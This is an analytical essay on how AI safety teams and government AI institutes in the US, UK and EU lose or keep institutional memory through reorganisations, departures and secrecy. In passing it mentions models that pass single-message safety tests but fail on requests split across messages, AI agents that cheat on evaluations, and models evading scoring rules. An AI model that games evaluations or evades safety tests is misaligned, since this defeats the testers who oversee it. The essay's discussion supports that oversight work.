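Spreading people across the company also helps preserve institutional memory. As the earlier calculation showed, a lesson is much more likely to survive a team's closure if some of the people who know it work elsewhere in the company.

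Critics of the mergers worry mostly about independence. TNW reports that safety teams inside a research division have less power to delay a product. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, OpenAI's safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. A tester who wants to stop a release may therefore have to persuade someone whose own success depends partly on releasing good models quickly. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position because they depended on program budgets.

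A specialist team also preserves knowledge in ways that scattered staff cannot easily match. Its members teach newcomers, discuss past failures and notice when someone proposes repeating one. A lone tester in a product group has nobody to pass this knowledge on to, and when that person is reassigned, the next manager may not realize that there was anything to hand over. The earlier calculation assumes that people who work elsewhere still remember the lesson and that colleagues know to ask them, which becomes less likely as each gets absorbed in a different product.

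A named team also helps regulators and journalists, because they know whom to question about a decision and can notice if the team disappears. OpenAI's denial in August at least identified Jain as the person all three research leaders report to.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people lower in the organization can stop work without first winning an argument. One OpenAI rule helps. When the company's monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes a tester's rank less important, at least in emergencies, but the rule does not cover slower decisions, such as whether a doubtful test result should delay a launch.

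A company could combine the two arrangements by placing most of its testers with the engineers and keeping a small central group, with its own budget, to maintain the tests, record the reasons for them and decide when a model has failed them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles part of this combination. No public data compare how many lessons companies lose under each arrangement, so the case for combining them rests on accident inquiries and on reasoning about where institutional memory is kept. The central group would also need protection from later reorganizations, or the company would again depend on a team that it can close in a day.

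### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Three older cases show the same pattern outside OpenAI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, Platformer reported at the time. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganization in October 2022 moved many of them elsewhere and left about seven. The team had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, so it preserved the principles better than the experience of applying them.

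Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, The Information reported that month. The move could have brought their knowledge closer to the products, which is the argument OpenAI's leaders now make, but it could also have left them with no time to use that knowledge.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, left within three months of each other in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said the company had fired her. The paper was published anyway, and many researchers have read its warnings. Wired reported that in early 2024 Google split up another group, Responsible Innovation, after its leader left. The group had reviewed products against the company's AI principles, and Google moved that work to its trust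 and safety staff.

Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, according to *One week in AI safety* (2026). They were not a safety team, but founders often know why a company built its systems in a particular way, and newcomers may need that knowledge to judge whether a safeguard can be removed. It is not publicly known whether the founders wrote any of it down.

Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned the same month. His resignation drew attention because his farewell letter warned that the world was in peril, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) treated it as one of several warnings from AI company staff. The team was not closed, but with Scandinaro's move to OpenAI, Anthropic lost two experienced safety people at about the same time. A company with a strong reputation for safety may be especially likely to lose such staff because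 rivals want to hire them.

### What people take to their next employer

Knowledge that one company loses may move to another with the staff who leave. Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 to continue the kind of research he had led at OpenAI. Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic that August, and by the following February he was at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Weng, who had run safety systems before Heidecke, also went there. By July 2026, several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*).

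Three founding members of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026) in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures had more to do with money than anything else. Access to computing power and frustration over the startup's unclear product plans may also have played a part. These three were not safety staff, but the same pay offers can attract safety testers, so a departure is not necessarily a protest. A company might therefore keep some of its safety knowledge by raising the pay of the people who have it.

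Staff moving between companies can be useful to the industry as a whole. Darr, Argote and Epple found that knowledge did not spread between pizza stores with different owners. Staff who change employers are one of the few ways it can. Someone who has seen a model pass every single-message test and then fail when a request was split across several messages can suggest the right check on their first day at a new company, so that company doesn't have to discover the danger itself.

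But files, test code and records of past model behavior belong to the old employer, and confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law usually prevent people from taking or describing them. People can take general skill and judgment with them more easily. They may be free to recommend testing split requests but unable to reveal the exact request that caused the failure or the model involved. The new company then has the rule without the full reason for it, and a skeptical manager there may drop it for the same reason as the manager in the invented case. To make the lesson convincing, the new team would have to reproduce the failure on its own model.

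Some contracts also bar departing employees from joining a competitor for a time. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, generally does not enforce such agreements, but Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them in the UK, with some lasting as long as a year. After a year, knowledge of one model's weaknesses may be nearly useless, though knowing how to look for them should still help.

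Secrecy can limit a company's institutional memory even before anyone leaves. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised". An employee in that position has little knowledge to take to a new job and can do little to replace a colleague who leaves. Brundage gave limits on publishing as one reason he resigned, and Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI. Former employees, rivals and regulators can all read published research, so when a company blocks a paper, preserving its findings depends more on the people who already know them.

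Some companies have also asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticize the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents required this promise for life, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it was removing them.

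A non-disparagement agreement can weaken institutional memory because the lessons of a failure almost always reflect badly on the company. Former employees who have signed one may hesitate to tell a journalist, a regulator or a new colleague that a test was inadequate, even if they would reveal no technical secret. They may also be unable to contradict the company if it describes a closed team's work as finished. Releasing them from the agreement removes the legal threat, but not their wish to stay on good terms with a company that may rehire them.

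These agreements also affect what outsiders can learn from the cases above. Much of the evidence about OpenAI in 2024 comes from a few people willing to speak, including one who risked his shares to do so. They may have been unhappier than most colleagues, which would make the losses look worse than they were. Others may have known about more serious losses and kept quiet.

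## Government AI institutes: renamings, changes of leader and lost staff

Governments publish more about their AI institutes than companies do about their safety teams. Reorganization announcements, advertisements for senior posts and open letters from legislators often let outsiders work out who left an institute and whether its duties changed, but reveal little about what knowledge it lost.

### Two new names for the US institute

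The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to write guidelines for safe AI and test new models. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025, but the institute survived, as Meyer reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025).

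In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same. The center would still evaluate what AI systems can do and where they are vulnerable, make voluntary agreements with companies and serve as the industry's main contact in government. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that the center would stay inside NIST.

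The second renaming, from CAISI to CAISSI, followed Trump's order of September 29, 2026, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains the new term as a better description of rapidly advancing technology. The center's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the sentence NIST used in 2025 to describe CAISI's role, with "AI" changed to "SI".

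| | AI Safety Institute (2023 to June 2025) | CAISI (June 2025 to September 2026) | CAISSI (since the September 2026 order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Guidelines for safe AI and tests of new models | Largely the same tasks, with more emphasis on innovation and foreign rivals | No new task apparent |
| Staff | Mostly recruits on probation in early 2025 | Some departures, number unclear | Number unclear |
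| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly until early 2025, then no permanent director | In 2026, two directors within four months, then an acting head | The same acting head |
| Published work | Guidelines developed with AI companies | Evaluations of AI models, mostly before June 2026 | Publication still halted in early November 2026 |

The first renaming brought some change in priorities. CAISI's current mandate concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also covers comparisons of American and foreign systems, and by September 2025 CAISI had begun publishing evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Staff will keep up their knowledge of these subjects by working on them, but the institute will probably lose anything it had learned about other harms.

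The second renaming seems to have changed only the center's name, but a name affects how easily people find old records. NIST created its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) nine years before the order and last modified it the day after the order. The description of the page's main picture still refers to AI. CAISSI's page lists an assessment under the name CAISI, so a researcher who wants the center's full history has to search for three names, two of which differ by one letter.

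The biggest changes to the center's work came between April and September 2026, when its name stayed the same, so the dates of its renamings don't show when it lost institutional memory.

### The cuts NIST expected and the staff it lost

In February 2025 the institute seemed about to lose most of its staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described it as "gutted" by cuts that NIST's staff were expecting any day, and Meyer reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which typically lasts a year in a federal job. This would spare the longest-serving staff at an older agency, but the institute was little more than a year old and most of its staff were still on probation, so the cuts could have removed nearly everyone who had ever tested a model there.

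Any account that treats the 500 dismissals as fact overstates the cut made that March. NIST fired 73 people, 42 of them in offices set up under the CHIPS Act to support semiconductor manufacturing, and none of the 73 were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals. Neither outlet gave a figure for the AI institute, which may have lost some administrators or policy staff but apparently kept its technical staff.

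Many more people left NIST in other ways. Kevin Stine, who runs its Information Technology Laboratory, told a meeting in early 2026 that the agency had lost more than 700 positions in a year through measures such as resignations and voluntary deferments (CyberScoop, *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities*, 2026). If that total includes the 73 dismissals, they make up about a tenth of it. AIP, a US physics organization, reported that NIST's workforce fell by 17%, compared with about 10% for the whole federal civilian workforce.

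NIST may have lost more institutional memory with each resignation than with each dismissal. Firing probationary staff removes recent recruits, but employees of any seniority can resign, and experienced specialists get the best offers from private companies. AIP also found that the science agencies lost the most people in administration and program management. Those employees write few technical papers, but they often know where an old agreement is and who negotiated it.

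Staff losses elsewhere at NIST also affected the AI center. NIST's 2025 notice named the Information Technology Laboratory as one of the groups the center would work with regularly. By early 2026 the laboratory had 289 people and had lost about 89 over the previous year, nearly a quarter of its staff if it hired nobody. Cybersecurity Dive reported on one round of departures from the laboratory's computer security division in 2025. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, predicted "a loss of critical institutional knowledge" and a significant reduction in useful NIST research.

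The division's encryption program is an early test of that prediction. Its staff confirm that commercial encryption products meet federal standards, which used to mean reading hundreds of pages for each product. David Hawes, who manages the program, said that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months "in spite of the loss" of colleagues, and that it would be much shorter if they had stayed. Output can therefore improve while an organization loses experience, especially when staff automate part of the work and follow a written standard. Written standards are less help in testing a new AI model, because testers often have to decide for themselves what a dangerous result would look like.

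It is unclear how many people left the AI center itself. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions departures but gives no number. It puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. At a center this small, a few resignations could remove everyone who understands a particular test.

### The center's disrupted year

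The center's leadership, publications and reporting line all changed within eight months of 2026:

- **April:** The White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him.
- **May:** The center announced wider testing agreements with AI companies. Later that month the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.
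- **June:** Trump ordered other agencies to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and officials told the center to stop publishing its evaluations.
- **July:** Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.
- **September:** The center received its third name.
- **November:** The Associated Press reported that center officials had received a request to report informally to a White House office.

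The White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. He left after four days, so he cannot have taken much of the center's institutional memory with him, but the center did lose the experience in model testing that he would have brought.

Fall's resignation may also have done less damage than his short tenure suggests. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (Axios' *Scoop* on the resignation), but in November the center still had no permanent head. Raman, who joined NIST from Purdue University only on June 30, also runs the rest of the agency.

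All three men came from outside the center, so its institutional memory during this period depended on their staff. Each new head needs those staff to explain why a test exists and how earlier models performed on it. He or she may cancel a test if its purpose sounds weak.

Even so, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted in May that the center had kept evaluating models and was expanding its work with companies, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. This supports FedScoop's view that the renamed body kept its main task, at least until the summer.

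The informal link to the White House is harder to judge because the evidence comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. The link could also leave gaps in the center's files, because advice that staff give in calls and conversations may go unrecorded, whereas a formal reporting line usually produces memos and minutes that successors can search.

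### What stopping publication does to memory elsewhere

The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of developing the classified tests. It also let the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

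Despite the halt, the center listed at least one assessment on its public page, of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained more narrowly that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. According to the Associated Press, publication had stopped altogether by November.

When an agency publishes an evaluation, universities, companies and other governments can keep their own copies, so the findings survive if the authors resign or a new administration clears the website. Outsiders can also rerun the tests and argue about the results, which keeps the findings in use. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible, writing that open findings help future researchers.

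Publication also helps an agency retain what its staff have learned. A recruit from a university or company can read its public reports before starting work, and a director appointed at short notice can learn from them without knowing whom to ask. The center's page still carries a research post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which a tester hired in 2028 could find even if everyone who had worked on the problem had left. If the same account were in a restricted file, the tester would first have to learn that it existed and might then need a security clearance to read it.

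As Khanna's letter illustrates, publishing findings also lets outsiders notice when later ones are missing. The absence of censorship findings was noticeable because the center had published such findings before. If an agency publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff have dropped a test, forgotten it or stopped reporting the result.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers repeat it, and a classified archive might preserve that account better than a busy public agency would. The center could withhold such details but publish the general lesson, for example that single-message tests had missed a danger, along with the date and the kind of model. This summary would preserve less than a full report, but it would be far more useful to outside testers than silence, and it would give later staff a reason to look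 for the restricted file.

The center stopped publishing between the removal of one director and the resignation of the next. Publication matters most for institutional memory at such times, when the people who did the work may soon leave.

### Continuity at the British institute

The UK set up its Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Meyer noted that the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation. This was a clearer change of task than either of the American renamings, and it gave staff who knew those subjects less reason to stay.

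The institute continued its main work of testing advanced models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. It grew from dozens of staff to hundreds over two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than half of them technical.

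Rapid growth can weaken institutional memory even if nobody leaves. If a team grows from 50 people to 200, at least three-quarters of its members were not there for its early mistakes and know about them only from colleagues or records. The newcomers may bring knowledge the founders lacked, so the institute is probably better informed overall. But the founders become harder to reach as more people need their time.

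The institute can still reach many of its founders. In 2025 its first director, Ollie Ilott, took a more senior AI post in the department that housed the institute. Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, then became interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

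De Zoete had led the setting up of the institute while he was the prime minister's AI adviser, a post he left in July 2024 (Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*). He should know why the founders designed it as they did, but he was away for two years while its staff tested several generations of models. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, can tell him much of what he missed. Burnikell was head of safety at the original taskforce and later ran the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official UK government biography, *Nate Burnikell*.

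Jade Leung, the chief technology officer who had helped build the research program, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced. This kind of arrangement costs little and lets colleagues ask about old decisions for months or years after someone leaves. It works best for people who leave on good terms, so the US center could hardly have offered Burns something similar.

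A larger reorganization came in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Three other departments or offices took over the rest of the work on science, technology and AI strategy, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that the old department had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation. Such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, much of it in lost productivity while staff deal with new computer systems, pay scales and responsibilities.

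Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* quotes Tom Hollywood, a consultant, who feared that the country would lose "institutional capabilities". The risk looks smaller for the institute itself, which moved as a whole and kept its name and duties. Ilott, a familiar senior colleague, is also now nearby, leading the AI Taskforce at the center of government (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)).

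The institute's outside connections may have suffered more. The advertisement for a new director that June gave a contact address at a department that was abolished weeks later. When de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of that department. An official looking for the institute through the old department would first need to know about the reorganization.

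### Fixed periods and expected terms

The institute competes for staff with companies that pay much more and hire much faster. Its usual candidates expect about a week between applying and starting work. British civil service rules normally require fair and open competition for jobs but allow time-limited exceptions for urgent needs and rare skills. In 2024 the institute asked the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help. The Commission devised "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a limited number of people for specified kinds of role without making a separate case for each. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the safeguards, which include several technical and behavioral interviews.

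Unlike an ordinary resignation, the end of a fixed-term appointment is known from the start, so a manager can arrange for the tester to overlap with a successor and set aside time for writing things down. But the tester is certain to leave unless the institute can extend the appointment or offer a permanent post.

Suppose every specialist on a team serves exactly two years, with evenly spread starting dates. Eighteen months after a near miss, a quarter of the people who saw it are still there, and after two years none are. If people instead left at random but still stayed two years on average, about 47% of the witnesses would remain after eighteen months and 37% after two years. Fixed terms therefore remove the few long-serving people an organization often relies on to remember its oldest lessons.

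This problem is worse when fixed-term contracts start at the same time. If an institute hires ten testers in one month for the same fixed term, they will all leave in one month too, which has much the same effect as closing their team. Spreading out the hiring and giving some of the best people permanent posts would prevent this. The commission has not published how many of the institute's technical staff are on fixed-term contracts, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

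In its June 2026 advertisement, *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute asked candidates to agree to stay for at least three years, which is longer than either Ilott or Beaumont ran the institute. The term is an expectation, not part of the contract, and neither side has to honor it. A prime minister can still move the director, and the director can still leave for a better job, but the stated term gives both sides a reason to discuss a handover before an early exit.

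The same advertisement describes two equal leaders, a director responsible for policy, security and operations, and a chief research officer responsible for science. Sharing the leadership helps preserve institutional memory if the two leave at different times, because the one who stays can brief the other's successor. It helps less if each knows little about the other's work.

### Inspect and what a tool can remember

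The British institute's most durable store of knowledge may be Inspect, the software it built for testing AI models and released for anyone to use and modify. A test written for Inspect typically contains a set of problems, instructions for giving them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers, so someone who has never met the test's author can run it on a new model and compare the results with earlier ones.

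Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect. If the British government closed its institute, those users would still have copies of the software and people who understood it. Shared tools also make staff easier to replace, because a recruit from another evaluator may already know the tools.

The software preserves the method better than the reasons for it. In the hypothetical split-request check, a test in Inspect could divide each request into ten parts and score the combined answer, but it would include the recipe that caused the alarm only if somebody added it as an example or comment. A scoring rule that worked for one model might also fail to detect the next model's evasions.

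If a widely used test has an error in its scoring rule, every institute that adopts the test repeats the error, and their matching results look like confirmation. Open code reduces this risk because outsiders can inspect it, but they will find the error only if they check the test instead of just running it.

### An empty post at the EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in June 2024, but the office's AI safety unit had no head until December 2025. According to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the new head had two decades of experience in digital policy. The office still lacked a lead scientific adviser, and a recent departure made more leadership changes likely.

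The unit had never had a head, so it did not lose an experienced one during those eighteen months. A vacancy of this kind harms institutional memory mainly because the organization fails to capture what its staff learn. Staff may learn something from an early dispute with a company, but nobody has the authority to turn the lesson into a routine, decide where to record it or make sure that the next team reads it. Junior staff can do some of this themselves, and they then know more about the unit's history than the head who eventually arrives.

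By the spring of 2026, the office had grown to more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The safety unit was substantial but far smaller than the British institute's technical staff, and its new head had been there for only a few months.

### How the three bodies compare

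| | US center | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Acting head and a small budget; unclear how many testers remain | About 200 staff, over 100 of them technical; several founders still within reach | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit; the unit's first head arrived in December 2025 |
| Files | Older evaluations are public, but few have appeared since June 2026 | Publishes research; now has to fit its records into a new department | Can require companies to supply information |
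| Tools | Some American evaluators use Inspect | Built Inspect and shares it | Can use Inspect, as anyone can |
| Legal footing | Relies on voluntary agreements with companies | Has no power to demand access to models | Has had powers under the AI Act to demand information and access since August 2026 |

The British institute is the best protected against ordinary turnover because its knowledge is spread among long-serving staff, former leaders and a public tool. But its access to new models depends on the goodwill of companies and, indirectly, of another government. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and early access resumed after 17 days. Testers who miss a model lose a point of comparison for the next one. This delay probably did little lasting harm, but a year without access would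 leave their skills and test results badly out of date even if no one left.

The US center is the most exposed of the three because its tests rely on voluntary agreements, its leaders have changed repeatedly, and outsiders now hold fewer copies of its findings. Representative Jay Obernolte has proposed making it a permanent unit of NIST by law. That would make the center harder to abolish and might encourage specialists to build careers there. But it might not prevent the White House from removing a director or stopping a report, so the legislation would also need to cover appointments and publication to protect the center's institutional memory.

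The EU has the strongest legal basis. Its officials' duties are set out in law, so their successors can read what they are supposed to do, and they can make a company hand over evidence that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation might never see. But they still need to know what to ask for, because a company can answer a vague request truthfully without revealing a weakness. An official who remembers how an earlier model failed will ask better questions than one who has only the text of the law.

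## Experiments and audits of ways to keep lessons

An organization that cannot stop people from leaving can try to lose less knowledge when they go by defining roles and procedures, building knowledge into tools, helping colleagues learn whom to ask, holding reviews after important events, or filing lessons in a database. Researchers and auditors have examined each of these remedies, mostly by measuring how well people work or how often they use the remedy. These measurements are better evidence of whether a remedy maintains performance than of whether it preserves a particular warning for years.

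### Defined roles and strict procedures

In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Rao and Argote, turnover did less harm to groups with defined roles and procedures than to groups without them. A newcomer to a group with defined roles inherits a description of the job, so the members don't have to work out again who does what, as they do in a looser group.

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, found a similar pattern in 48 months of turnover data from the US stores of a large retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the company's standard procedures, but rising turnover did not hurt performance in stores whose managers enforced them.

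The chain did not assign strict managers to stores at random, so those managers may also have been better at other things, such as training recruits. The laboratory experiment makes it less likely that such skills explain the whole difference. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that repeats known tasks, which would cover rerunning an established safety test but not designing a new one.

Strict procedures may also protect an organization from turnover only up to a point. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) used data from 30 divisions of a single agency. For tasks with many set rules, performance was best at a moderate level of turnover. March's simulated organization behaved similarly when its members learned the code quickly. Thirty divisions are too few to establish the best level for other organizations.

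In the invented case of the split-request check, a strict manager would have kept the check just because it was on the list, along with every useless entry.

### Tools that a new shift inherits

A factory that opens with one shift and later adds a second on the same machines provides a natural test of how much knowledge is in the equipment and how much is in the workers. The second shift would start from nothing if all the knowledge were in the first shift's heads, and level with the first if it were all in the machines.

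*An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) studied a truck plant that added a second shift, and found that the first shift's knowledge carried over quickly. Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* describes a similar result at a car plant. The first shift started with a high defect rate. When the second shift began weeks later, its defect rate was much lower than the first shift's was by then, and it stayed lower for the rest of the production year. The second shift's workers were probably less experienced, because senior employees chose their shift first and mostly took the earlier one.

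At both plants, newcomers had help from the equipment and from the first shift, who were still there to answer questions and explain a machine's quirks. So neither plant shows what happens once the original workers have gone. The US government tried to restart production of Fogbank after almost everyone who had made it had left. That case is closer to the closure of a team, and it went much worse.

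An AI company's closest equivalent to the shared machinery is an automated test, which a new employee can run alone but may need help to interpret. A company about to close or merge a safety team could therefore learn more from its tests by having the outgoing and incoming testers work together on at least one release.

### Knowing whom to ask

Psychologists use the term "transactive memory system" for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe the experiment that started this line of research. Laboratory groups assembled electronics, and those whose members had trained together remembered more about the task, coordinated better and performed better than those whose members had trained separately.

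People lost this advantage when they switched groups in a 1996 experiment cited by Kush (2016) in *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems*. Kush also describes a 2007 experiment by Kyle Lewis and colleagues, in which groups that replaced some of their members did worse than both intact groups and groups of strangers. The remaining members had assumed that the newcomer would do what the departed member had done, so they kept a division of work that no longer suited the people in the group, while the strangers had no earlier division of work to keep.

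Kush's own experiment had a different result. He had 68 groups of three build electronic circuits, trained some to have strong shared knowledge of who knew what, and replaced a member in some groups. Turnover hurt the groups with weak shared knowledge, unless their members changed roles after the newcomer arrived. Kush had expected it to hurt the strong groups most, because their members depended on each other more. The two experiments therefore leave unsettled whether shared knowledge hurts or protects a group after a member leaves. Both suggest that a group should reconsider who does what when someone new joins, at least if its members do not know each other's skills well.

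With Linda Argote and Brandy Aven, Kush also tested 109 groups of four on a programming task and a creative task. Members could communicate only by text message. In some groups, all messages went through one central person, while in the others anyone could write to anyone. Half the groups had a member replaced midway. The centralized groups performed worse than the others when membership was stable but better when a member was replaced, much like the hierarchies in Carley's simulations. It made little difference whether a centralized group lost its central person or someone else. That result is unlikely to hold for a veteran whom a whole department consults, because the central person in the experiment had only part of one session to learn anything the others didn't know.

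According to Kush, an experiment in 2000 showed that groups can develop some of this shared knowledge without training together if someone tells them about each other's skills. A safety team could do this with little effort by giving each recruit a one-page list of who has tested what and who remembers which failure. But the participants in these experiments worked together only for hours, and a real team's list would go out of date with every departure. After a team closed, the list would help only if it included former members' new contact details and they were willing to answer.

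### Reviews soon after the event

In a debrief, which the US Army calls an after-action review, people discuss a recent event, work out what went well or badly and decide what to do differently. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies in a 2013 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. The samples covered 2,136 teams and individuals. To count as a debrief, a session had to meet four conditions:

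- Participants took an active part and were not just told how to improve.
- The purpose was to learn and not to judge or punish.
- The discussion was about specific events.
- The information came from more than one source, such as several team members or a video.

Performance was on average 0.67 standard deviations better with debriefs than without them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which matches a change in rank rather than a 25% higher score. A typical team that held debriefs would outperform about 75% of the teams that did not, instead of 50%. That is a large gain for sessions that lasted 18 minutes on average. Muñoz et al. (2022) cite a later meta-analysis with a slightly larger effect, 0.79.

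Some of the more striking results are based on little data. Debriefs with a facilitator had three times the effect of debriefs without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. The effect was 1.20 when the discussion was about the team and researchers measured the team's performance. Without two unusually large results, it falls to 0.55, close to the overall effect of 0.54 without outliers. Many studies also did not randomly assign people to debriefs.

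The bigger gap for institutional memory is that these studies measured what the participants themselves did next, usually in a simulation. Only six of the 46 samples came from real work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli leave it to future research whether people who debrief with one team can use what they learned in another. The studies therefore show that debriefs help people draw lessons, but not whether those lessons are kept. A debrief can also spread a lesson from the one tester who found a problem to the whole team, which protects the lesson if one person resigns but not if the team is closed.

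### NASA's lessons database

A database of lessons should survive a closure, since its entries remain when the people who wrote them leave. NASA has run one of the best documented, the Lessons Learned Information System, since the 1990s to help managers learn from the failures and successes of other projects. Two audits, ten years apart, examined whether managers were learning from it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed all 192 of NASA's program and project managers in 2001, and 115 replied. GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports that 27% of managers had not known about NASA's lessons database before the survey, although they were required to consult it before major milestones. In the previous two years, 23% had submitted a lesson and 43% had not. The report also found that 53% found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

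The managers gave practical reasons. The database held more than 900 lessons on many subjects, and its search function was poor. One official said reviewing them took about two weeks. Staff had little time to write up lessons, and some managers feared that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. Most managers learned from project reviews and conversations with colleagues instead, and their favorite suggestion for improvement was mentoring. Mentoring would have left the lessons in people's memories when NASA was already losing expertise through departures.

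GAO also describes a lesson that NASA did not apply to a later design. After the failure of the Mars Observer mission, launched in 1992, NASA concluded that a spacecraft should send data about its condition during critical moments. But its engineers built the Mars Polar Lander with no way to send such data during its descent. NASA lost the lander in December 1999. A review board concluded that the movement of the legs as they unfolded had probably caused the software to register a landing and shut down the engines too early. Data from the descent would not have saved the lander, but could have shown the board what had happened. The audit does not establish that the designers had forgotten the lesson. They may have known it and left out the equipment to save money.

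A decade later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) covered 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects that NASA had launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen of the 28 project managers had used the database, and six had found it useful. One had found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve had contributed a lesson, and only ten knew about the rule on contributing. Some thought their projects were too unusual to learn from other projects.

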